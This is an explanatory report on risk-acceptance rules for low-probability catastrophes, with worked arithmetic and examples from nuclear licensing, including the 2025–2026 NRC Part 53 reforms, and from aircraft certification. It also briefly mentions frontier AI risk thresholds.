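# How organizations decide whether to release a product when the estimated chance of catastrophe is below one percent

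## What does a small chance of catastrophe mean at a release decision?

A release decision is the choice of whether to license a reactor, certify an aircraft, launch a spacecraft, approve a medicine, ship software or deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many of these products carry a small chance of disaster that engineering cannot entirely remove. Regulators and companies have rules for deciding when that chance is low enough. The rules differ widely between fields, but they use the same few concepts and some simple arithmetic.

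Suppose a team has finished a product, put all the planned safeguards in place, and estimates a 0.5% chance that releasing it will cause a disaster. At that rate, about one in 200 such releases would be expected to cause one. The manager must now decide whether to release the product or hold it. Whether the risk is low enough depends on what counts as a disaster, whether the 0.5% applies to each release, each year or some other unit, how many people could die at once, how good the evidence is, and which rule the team has to satisfy.

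A *catastrophe* is an outcome in the worst class that a field's rules define. For an airliner, it is a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing; for a reactor, it may be severe core damage. The team's 0.5% is a *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards are added. The distinction matters because a residual risk estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the safeguards will work.

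A *risk threshold* is the likelihood of a given harm above which an organization must add safeguards or refuse the release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company making a go/no-go decision necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written down a threshold. A threshold must include both a likelihood and a severity, so "no more than 0.5%" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the harm.

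Multiplying the chance of a disaster by its size gives the *expected loss*. If the team's disaster would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000, or five deaths. No single release can have that result, since either nobody dies or about 1,000 people do. *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls this use of averages "seriously misleading" for rare accidents. Its example is an accident that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is one death a year, but no year could have that outcome. The advisers would use the average only over periods much longer than the typical gap between accidents. For the team, that gap is 200 releases, probably more than it will ever make.

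### Counting the exposure

A probability makes sense only with a stated *exposure unit*, which is the flight hour, reactor-year, mission, patient or release over which it is counted. Comparing two figures in different units requires converting one of them, which often changes how the risk looks.

If the team's 0.5% chance of catastrophe applies independently to each of 20 releases, the chance that all 20 are safe is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.5%. A company that ships every quarter would reach 20 releases in five years.

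That calculation assumes that the 20 releases fail independently. If they share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance of any disaster stays at 0.5%, but a failure would mean 20 disasters. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 in both cases.

Risks that run continuously are usually stated as a rate. At a rate *f* over a period *t*, the expected number of events is *ft*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−ft). The IAEA advisers note that the two are nearly equal while *ft* is below about 0.1, if events are independent and the rate is constant. Neither condition always holds. Earthquakes in one area come in related series, and the rate of equipment faults changes with the equipment's age.

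At a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, *ft* for one reactor running 40 years is 0.004, or a 0.4% chance, which is close to the team's figure. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* lists about 440 power reactors worldwide. Over 40 years they would accumulate 17,600 reactor-years, which at the same rate means about 1.8 expected core-damage events and an 83% chance of at least one. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* table listed 417 reactors in July 2026, which lowers the expected number to 1.7. An owner looking at one plant and a government looking at the world fleet can therefore agree on the rate and still reasonably disagree about whether it is low.

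Converting an accident rate into an expected number of accidents can change whether a risk seems acceptable. MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) took 1 in 10,000 reactor-years as the experts' best estimate of the core-damage rate for US plants and applied it to a scenario in which world nuclear capacity tripled by 2050. With more reactors running at the same risk per reactor, the expected total was four core-damage accidents in 50 years. The researchers judged that unacceptable and wanted one or fewer, so they called for a rate ten times lower.

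The choice of unit can also leave some accidents out of a risk estimate. Nuclear regulators have traditionally counted risk per reactor because analysts studied each reactor separately. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that the 2011 accidents at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, drew attention to events that strike several reactors on one site at once. It also reports that regulators are still working out how to set safety goals for a whole site.

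### One death and a thousand deaths

*Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person dies. *Societal risk* concerns the effects of an accident on many people at once, and the IAEA advisers also include evacuation, food bans and economic loss. A product can have low individual risk but high societal risk, or the reverse.

A household appliance and a chemical works beside a city could each expose one million people to risk for a year, with an expected loss of five deaths in each case.

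| | Appliance | Chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| How people die | Separately, each person running a risk of 5 in a million | Together, in one accident with a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 5 | 5 |
| Average risk to each person | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| Chance of more than 15 deaths | Under 0.01% | 0.5% |

The appliance will almost certainly kill at least one person but fewer than 20. The works will probably kill nobody, but its worst case is 200 times the average. Expected loss and individual risk don't show this difference.

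Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does separate them. Its guide to how it makes decisions, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public. Both products carry one-twentieth of that risk. For major industrial sites, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The estimated frequency for the works, 1 in 200 a year, is 25 times that limit.

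Gordon and colleagues report that Dutch nuclear rules limit the frequency of accidents that kill *n* people off site, for *n* above 10, to 10⁻³/*n*² per year. That allows an accident with 100 deaths once in 10 million years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, so the rule allows fewer expected deaths per year as accidents get larger. This is consistent with the IAEA advisers' observation that society reacts more sharply to several deaths in one event than to a larger number spread over many.

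It is much harder to justify how steeply a limit should fall than to justify that it should fall at all. Analysts plot the frequency of accidents killing *N* or more people against *N*, on an FN-curve, and regulators then draw a line across the plot. The IAEA advisers thought that the choice of line "seems always to be arbitrary". HSE took its line from a political precedent rather than deriving it. Ministers had judged that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements.

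Limits on individual risk can also be too weak for accidents that would not kill many people. The IAEA advisers considered a reactor accident that would give a neighbor a radiation dose with a 1 in 200 chance of eventually being fatal. Such an accident could happen once every 500 years without pushing the neighbor's risk of death above their proposed limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. But the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life would be about 8%, which the advisers rounded to one in ten. They judged this probably intolerable because of the emergency measures the accident would lead to, and suggested that the chance of such an accident should be no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year.

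### What a clean record can establish

So far we have taken the 0.5% as given. Often a team's best evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet, and the *rule of three* gives the strongest safety claim that this record can support.

Let the true chance of disaster be *p* per trial, and suppose *n* independent trials have passed without one. The chance of a record that clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

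(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and warns against treating a technique as safe because its count of bad outcomes is zero. If a surgeon has operated on 600 patients with a new technique and none has died, the data are still compatible with a death rate of 3/600, or 0.5%. The product team is in the same position. It would need about 600 clean trials before experience alone could rule out a risk above 0.5%, and 20 clean releases would only rule out risks above roughly 14%. (The approximation gives 15%; it is slightly loose when *n* is small.)

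For rarer events, it becomes impractical to collect enough operating experience to bound the probability. The nuclear industry has about 20,000 reactor-years of experience. Even a perfect record of that length would only bound the core-damage rate at 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the record is not perfect. Several fields therefore use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of component failures and human errors.

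The bound is easy to misuse because it is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. A team that ranks two products with clean records by their bounds will prefer the one with more trials, even if the other is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If two components each had a true rate exactly equal to their bound, the chance of both having clean records would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so a calculation that assumes both rates is much more cautious than its 95% label suggests. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that such caution can backfire when the figure is used in a later decision. They prefer to start from what is already known about similar cases and update it with the record. That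 seems right where good prior knowledge exists. With a truly new product, the prior is itself a guess, and the rule of three at least shows how little the record has established.

### Four kinds of acceptance rule

Even with a trustworthy estimate, an organization needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to ship. The rules in use fall into four broad kinds.

Under a fixed numerical limit, an organization compares its estimate with a number set in advance. US aviation guidance, for example, sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour, and many nuclear regulators have figures for core damage. HSE traces such limits to equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to rationalize accepting a risk when the product is finished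 and the launch date is near. But people may then face pressure to lower the estimate instead, and Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low numbers among the drawbacks of risk thresholds.

Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an organization must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard would halve the team's 0.5% risk, preventing 2.5 expected deaths. If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the team would buy it only if it cost less than the value placed on those lives. Under ALARP, the team must buy it even if it costs somewhat more, and may decline only if the cost is grossly disproportionate. ALARP alone sets no maximum acceptable risk, so HSE adds an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and a lower limit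 of about 1 in a million a year, below which it does not usually press for further reduction. The HSE web page for the document, updated in July 2024, still presents this as the approach its inspectors use.

A team can weigh its product's benefits against its harms, which is largely how medicines regulators work. If the product would save 50 lives on average, five expected deaths may look acceptable. The objection is that a large enough benefit could then justify any risk, including one to people who receive none of the benefit. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain settings because it doesn't deal well with harms that nobody can quantify.

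The remaining kind of rule requires a process or an argument, with or without a number. An organization may have to use the best available technology, pass specified tests, or write a *safety case*, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do instead of to an estimated probability. Such requirements help most when the odds are too uncertain to compare with a limit. But HSE observes that a pure best-technology rule would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as pharmaceutical factories, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out hazards its writers never thought of.

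The same product can pass one of these rules and fail another. The chemical works meets HSE's limit for individuals but breaks its limit for mass deaths, and it might pass a rule that weighs benefits if the city needed what it made. The outcome also depends on how binding a number is. Gordon and colleagues found that some nuclear regulators treat their figures as formal limits while others use them as objectives or aids to judgment, so an estimate above the figure stops a release in one country and prompts further discussion in another.

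## How does nuclear licensing set and apply numerical risk limits?

To license a reactor, regulators mainly check its design against engineering rules. They use numerical risk limits to judge whether those rules are strict enough and whether a plant may depart from one of them. The limits cover two kinds of catastrophe. In *core damage*, the reactor loses cooling for long enough to damage its fuel severely. In a *large early release*, a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the containment building before people nearby can leave, so some could die of radiation within weeks.

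US nuclear power had no numerical risk limits for its first two decades. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), early regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection against them, but never calculated the risk that remained.

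### The first numbers

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a numerical limit on how frequent a reactor accident of a given size could be. Designers at the time planned for a "maximum credible accident" and set aside anything worse. Farmer thought no sharp boundary separated credible from incredible accidents, and that designers should consider the whole range and estimate how often each could happen. He plotted the amount of radioactive iodine-131 an accident would release against its frequency, and drew a line above which an accident was too frequent for the amount it released.

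Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. A slope of −1 would have allowed the same expected release at every size. The Dutch rule described earlier has a slope of −2.

The slope sets the trade-off between an accident's size and its frequency, but someone still has to decide how high the line should be. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from people's behavior. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving, flying, hunting and smoking, and compared them with the benefits people received. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than risks imposed by others, and that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. A power station imposes its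 risk on its neighbors, so by this reasoning it has to meet the stricter standard.

Starr's method assumes that people knew the risks they were running and could have refused them. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking people, who said the current risks of many activities were too high. Behavior is therefore weak evidence of consent, though it does show which risks a society already lives with.

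By 1981 Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body, and was proposing that nuclear power's risk of death to any person be capped at 1 in 10,000 per year, with a far lower design target. He also argued that utilities might want more safety than the public would demand, because an accident can destroy a plant, and the utility's investment, without hurting anyone outside it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which calls for similarly settled limits on military AI, reports his view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk and does not extend to deciding whether it is acceptable.

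More proposals followed, and Solomon and Nelson (1982) assessed about 90 safety criteria and goals in a review for the RAND Corporation.

### Britain's bands and the gross disproportion test

The three bands that HSE now applies across industry (unacceptable, ALARP and broadly acceptable) began as nuclear policy. The inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that HSE publish its view of tolerable risk, and HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992).

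The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear licensing, gives its inspectors two figures for each kind of risk in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014, revised 2020): a *basic safety level* and a *basic safety objective*. ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the level. Once a plant reaches the objective, inspectors need not press for further safety improvements.

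| Risk from accidents | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident giving someone off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident causing 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

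Most of ONR's figures guide inspectors' judgment and have no legal force. ALARP is legally binding and applies even to a plant that meets every objective. A plant whose risks fall between the two columns therefore has no right to a license if its owner could cheaply make it safer.

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal gave no figure for how large a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. In evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

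Suppose a new cooling pump would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year over a plant's remaining 40 years, or 0.4 deaths in all. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £800,000. Under HSE's factors, which are rules of thumb, the operator must buy the pump at any price up to £1.6 million (twice the benefit) if the public's risk is already low, and up to £8 million (ten times the benefit) if the risk is near the upper limit. The operator has to make the case that a precaution costs too much.

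### How the US goals became plant limits

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety goals explicitly. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drafted a set of goals in 1980. The commission adopted a final policy in 1986, after two revisions and a two-year trial.

That policy has two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or below that of other ways of generating electricity. To gauge whether plants meet the goals, the Commission set two *quantitative health objectives*:

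- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives in deaths per person per year are therefore:

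0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death

0.001 × (2 × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer

The Commission chose the 0.1% figure by judgment. It thought this was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

A reactor designer cannot easily work with deaths per neighbor, because that figure depends on the weather, the evacuation and the site as well as the plant. The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins, a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large-early-release frequency of 10⁻⁵. Each one protects the matching health objective if the accident, once it happens, is unlikely enough to kill a particular neighbor:

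(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 5% for prompt death after a large early release

(2 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 2% for fatal cancer after core damage

In a 2007 feasibility study, NUREG-1860, NRC staff used results for the Surry plant in Virginia to estimate these chances at about 3% and 0.4%. Both are below the maximum, so a plant that meets the stand-ins should also meet the health objectives.

The 10⁻⁴ limit was based on what analysts could demonstrate and what the industry could survive before anyone tied it to the health of people living near reactors. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee proposed 10⁻⁴ for large-scale fuel melting in 1980, partly because it doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower figure, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, backed the same number in 1981, arguing that accidents as serious as Three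 Mile Island would then recur only once in several decades.

The release limit took longer to settle. In 1986 the Commission suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define the term. Its staff tried to define it until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. In 1997 the staff proposed a limit of once in 100,000 reactor-years for large *early* releases, chosen to meet the prompt-death objective without being unnecessarily strict.

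The goals also cover only deaths among individuals near the plant and set no limit on total deaths or contaminated land. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi forced well over 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt radiation deaths, so an accident like it would hardly count against the first objective. In 2012 most of the advisory committee supported exploring changes to how the NRC treats economic harm, but the Commission chose instead to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

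### Building an estimate with an event tree

To compare a plant with these limits, analysts estimate how often its core would be damaged. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, which starts with an *initiating event*, such as a pipe break or a power failure, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A branching diagram called an *event tree* shows these possibilities.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply on average once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. There is a 0.2% chance that both emergency generators then fail. If they do, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core for several hours, but it has a 5% chance of failing. If the pump works, the operators must restore power before its batteries run down, and there is a 10% chance that they do not.

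| Generators | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0499 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 8.55 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail | Works | No | Core damage | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late to help | Core damage | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each frequency is the product of the figures along its path. The third, for example, is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.1. Adding the frequencies of the two core damage sequences gives 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If the containment has a 10% chance of failing early after core damage, the frequency of a large early release from this cause is 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Analysts repeat the calculation for every initiating event they can identify and add up the results. A full assessment then estimates how the released material would spread and how many people it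 would harm.

The branch probabilities come from equipment records, studies of human error and *fault trees*, which trace a system's failure back to the parts that could cause it. The hardest figure to estimate in this example is the 0.2% chance that both generators fail. If each generator fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.04% of the time. The higher figure allows for shared causes, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake on both machines. An analyst who overlooked shared causes would underestimate the core-damage frequency by a factor of five. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment they powered.

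### Deciding on a plant change

The NRC uses these estimates most often for existing plants. An owner who wants to change a plant's license can support the request with a risk assessment under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998. The guide groups changes by how much they would increase the frequency of core damage.

| Added core damage per reactor-year | How the NRC normally responds |
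|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change, even without a calculated total for the plant, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider the change |

The bands for large early releases are ten times lower, with a total of 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the owner of the plant in the event tree wants permission to keep a generator out of service for 14 days of maintenance instead of three. The plant's total core-damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and its large-early-release frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁶. Longer outages would raise the chance that neither generator is available from 0.2% to 0.25%. The frequency of core damage from power failures would rise from 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.81 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The frequency of large early releases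 would rise by 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both increases fall in the middle band and both totals are below their limits, so the NRC would consider the request.

The regulator could still refuse the change, because the guide also requires it to comply with existing regulations (or come with a request for an exemption), preserve defense in depth and adequate safety margins, and include a plan for monitoring the results. *Defense in depth* means having several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. If the owner's calculation depended on one operator connecting a portable pump within an hour, reviewers might reject the change even though the calculated risk was acceptable. They might also ask for a spare generator on site during the maintenance. The guide doesn't treat the boundaries between bands as sharp lines, and it calls for closer review of results near them. Reviewers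 also watch the cumulative effect, because ten changes of this size would nearly double the plant's core-damage frequency.

When the NRC wants a safeguard added to an existing plant, it must show that the safeguard would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the safeguard is necessary for adequate protection. Under its guidelines, a reduction in core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ or more is clearly substantial. A plant already at 4 × 10⁻⁵ cannot be improved by that much, so the NRC would have to rely on a smaller reduction and on judgment. In Britain, the owner of the same plant would have to show that the safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit to avoid adding it.

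### Comparing the estimates with the accident record

The first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants was the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975, known as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT analyzed two US plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most melts to kill few people or none. In a widely quoted executive summary, they estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident among 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

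The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them. The reasons included poor data, weak treatment of failures with a shared cause, and the difficulty of predicting what operators would do. The group also said the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

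Two months later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to risk. The accident therefore supported using the method to find a plant's weak points, which requires only a rough ranking of the possible accidents, but it was much weaker evidence that the estimate of total risk was right.

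Commercial plants have now run long enough to check the total roughly. In about 20,000 reactor-years, they have had three accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of three or more in that time depends on the true rate as follows.

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
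|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (the NRC's benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the WASH-1400 estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ (a common target for newer designs) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is compatible with the NRC's benchmark and somewhat worse than Rasmussen's team predicted. It is very hard to reconcile with an average of 10⁻⁵ for the reactors that have operated worldwide.

The result depends on what counts as an accident. Fukushima damaged three cores, so counting damaged reactors gives five, or 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident but adding the partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966), Lucens in Switzerland (1969) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) gives seven accidents, or about 1 per 2,900. Rose and Sweeting, in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), estimated 1 per 3,704 and found little or no sign that the industry's safety had improved with experience. Raju,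 in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2016), concluded that the record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions.

The industry replies that these accidents are weak evidence about the safety of a plant that a Western regulator would license today. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with an unstable core and no Western-style containment. Three Mile Island led to better operator training and control rooms, and after Fukushima many plants added portable pumps and generators and reviewed their flood defenses. Several of the partial melts happened in small early reactors of types that almost nobody builds now. According to the NRC history, the estimated risk of new designs is a tenth or less of that of operating reactors. Some statistical evidence also supports the claim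 of improvement. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) found that the rate of nuclear incidents and accidents fell substantially after Chernobyl, although the worst ones still dominated the total damage.

The reply is right that a worldwide average is a poor forecast for one modern plant, and a new reactor shouldn't be expected to repeat the faults of Chernobyl. But the industry could have made the same argument before Fukushima, when the earlier accidents already looked like products of bad design or bad training. It also doesn't yet have a clean record long enough to prove the lower figures. US plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without severe core damage, which by the rule of three only excludes rates above about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Estimates of 10⁻⁵ or below therefore rest on analysis, which assumes that the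 analysts have identified every important way a plant can fail.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The administration wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The NRC was already working on one major revision, because a 2019 law required it to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The existing rules were written for water-cooled designs. The NRC issued the new rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, and they took effect on April 29. Applicants can use either Part 53 or the older rules.

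The NRC staff's draft of Part 53 contained a paragraph that would have made the numerical health objectives legally binding on each plant. Commissioner Caputo deleted it in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. She argued that the Commission had always meant the safety goals to apply to plants in general. In 1990 the Commission had already ruled that risk estimates were too uncertain for the objectives to serve as licensing requirements. She also objected that a fixed risk limit would prevent the NRC from weighing costs, which she said the law requires it to do unless a measure is necessary for adequate protection.

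In 2024 the Commission told its staff to remove the numerical limits from the rule. The final rule requires an applicant to propose "comprehensive risk metrics" and matching objectives that the NRC finds acceptable and that provide "an appropriate level of safety" (quoted in American Nuclear Society, *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations*, 2026). Applicants may still use the figures of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, or they may use core-damage frequency, though that measure means little for a molten-salt reactor because its fuel is already liquid.

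According to *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026), risk assessment was largely supplementary under the older rules but is central to safety classification, emergency planning and security under Part 53. The NRC also dropped the *single-failure criterion*, which required safety systems to still work after any one component fails. On its Part 53 web page, the agency argues that the criterion ignored how much each component matters to risk, and that risk evaluation, defense in depth and performance monitoring can serve the same purpose better.

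Supporters mainly value the speed and flexibility. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the change removes friction from rules written when engineers knew less and had poorer tools, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Jeremy Bowen, a senior NRC official, expected design approvals to take 18 months or less and said application costs could fall by half or more.

Critics with different aims object to the missing number. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often opposes the industry on safety, told the NRC that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, criticizes the rule for not clearly defining "safe enough" and leaving applicants uncertain. Another commenter warned that the NRC could hold similar applicants to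 different standards, and predicted that most would use the old health objectives because developing and defending a new measure takes years. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby, wanted still more flexibility and asked the NRC to move risk metrics from the rule to guidance.

In its replies to these comments, the NRC (2026) kept the requirement in the rule but declined to set a number, saying that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. This is consistent with its policy since 1986, under which the health objectives were never binding. In practice, an applicant may now propose both the risk estimate and the standard for judging it. The effect of this change will depend on which standards the agency accepts. In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*,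 describing the approaches that its staff would approve.

Further proposals followed from the executive order. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to delete the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American relative of ALARP, as Nuclear News reported in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The dose limits would stay the same, but a plant that met them would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses further. In a separate proposal, the NRC would set "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for deciding which accidents belong in a reactor's design basis, the set of events its safety systems must be able to handle. That would bring back the kind of formal boundary Farmer objected to in 1967, but with a stated frequency.

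## How do aircraft certifiers use the one-in-a-billion standard?

Regulators approve an airliner's design once, and the manufacturer may then build thousands of copies. Certifiers list the design's *failure conditions*, such as losing all flight controls or having an engine reverse its thrust in the air, and assess how severe each would be and how often it could happen. The worst are classed as *catastrophic*, meaning they would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

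The one-in-a-billion figure comes from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which does not have the force of law. It accompanies the current rule for large airplanes, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which does not include the figure. The rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

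### Where the number came from

British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. As the FAA recounts, they started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, from all causes. They estimated that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions:

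10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition

At first, regulators limited only the total probability of catastrophic failure, to 10⁻⁷. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they gave each failure condition an equal share of that limit. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the one-in-a-billion figure since.

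The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was chosen for convenience. The calculation also started from an accident rate, whereas the NRC's health objectives start from the risks that a reactor's neighbors already face. The FAA aimed to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

As with reactors, the same rate allows more accidents as a fleet grows. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly about 430 million hours in all. Over that time, one failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.43 accidents. The chance of at least one accident would be 35%, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that nobody should expect the failure to happen. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of 43 accidents. Manufacturers can do better than the limit, and the FAA warns that meeting the number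 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### Matching probability to severity

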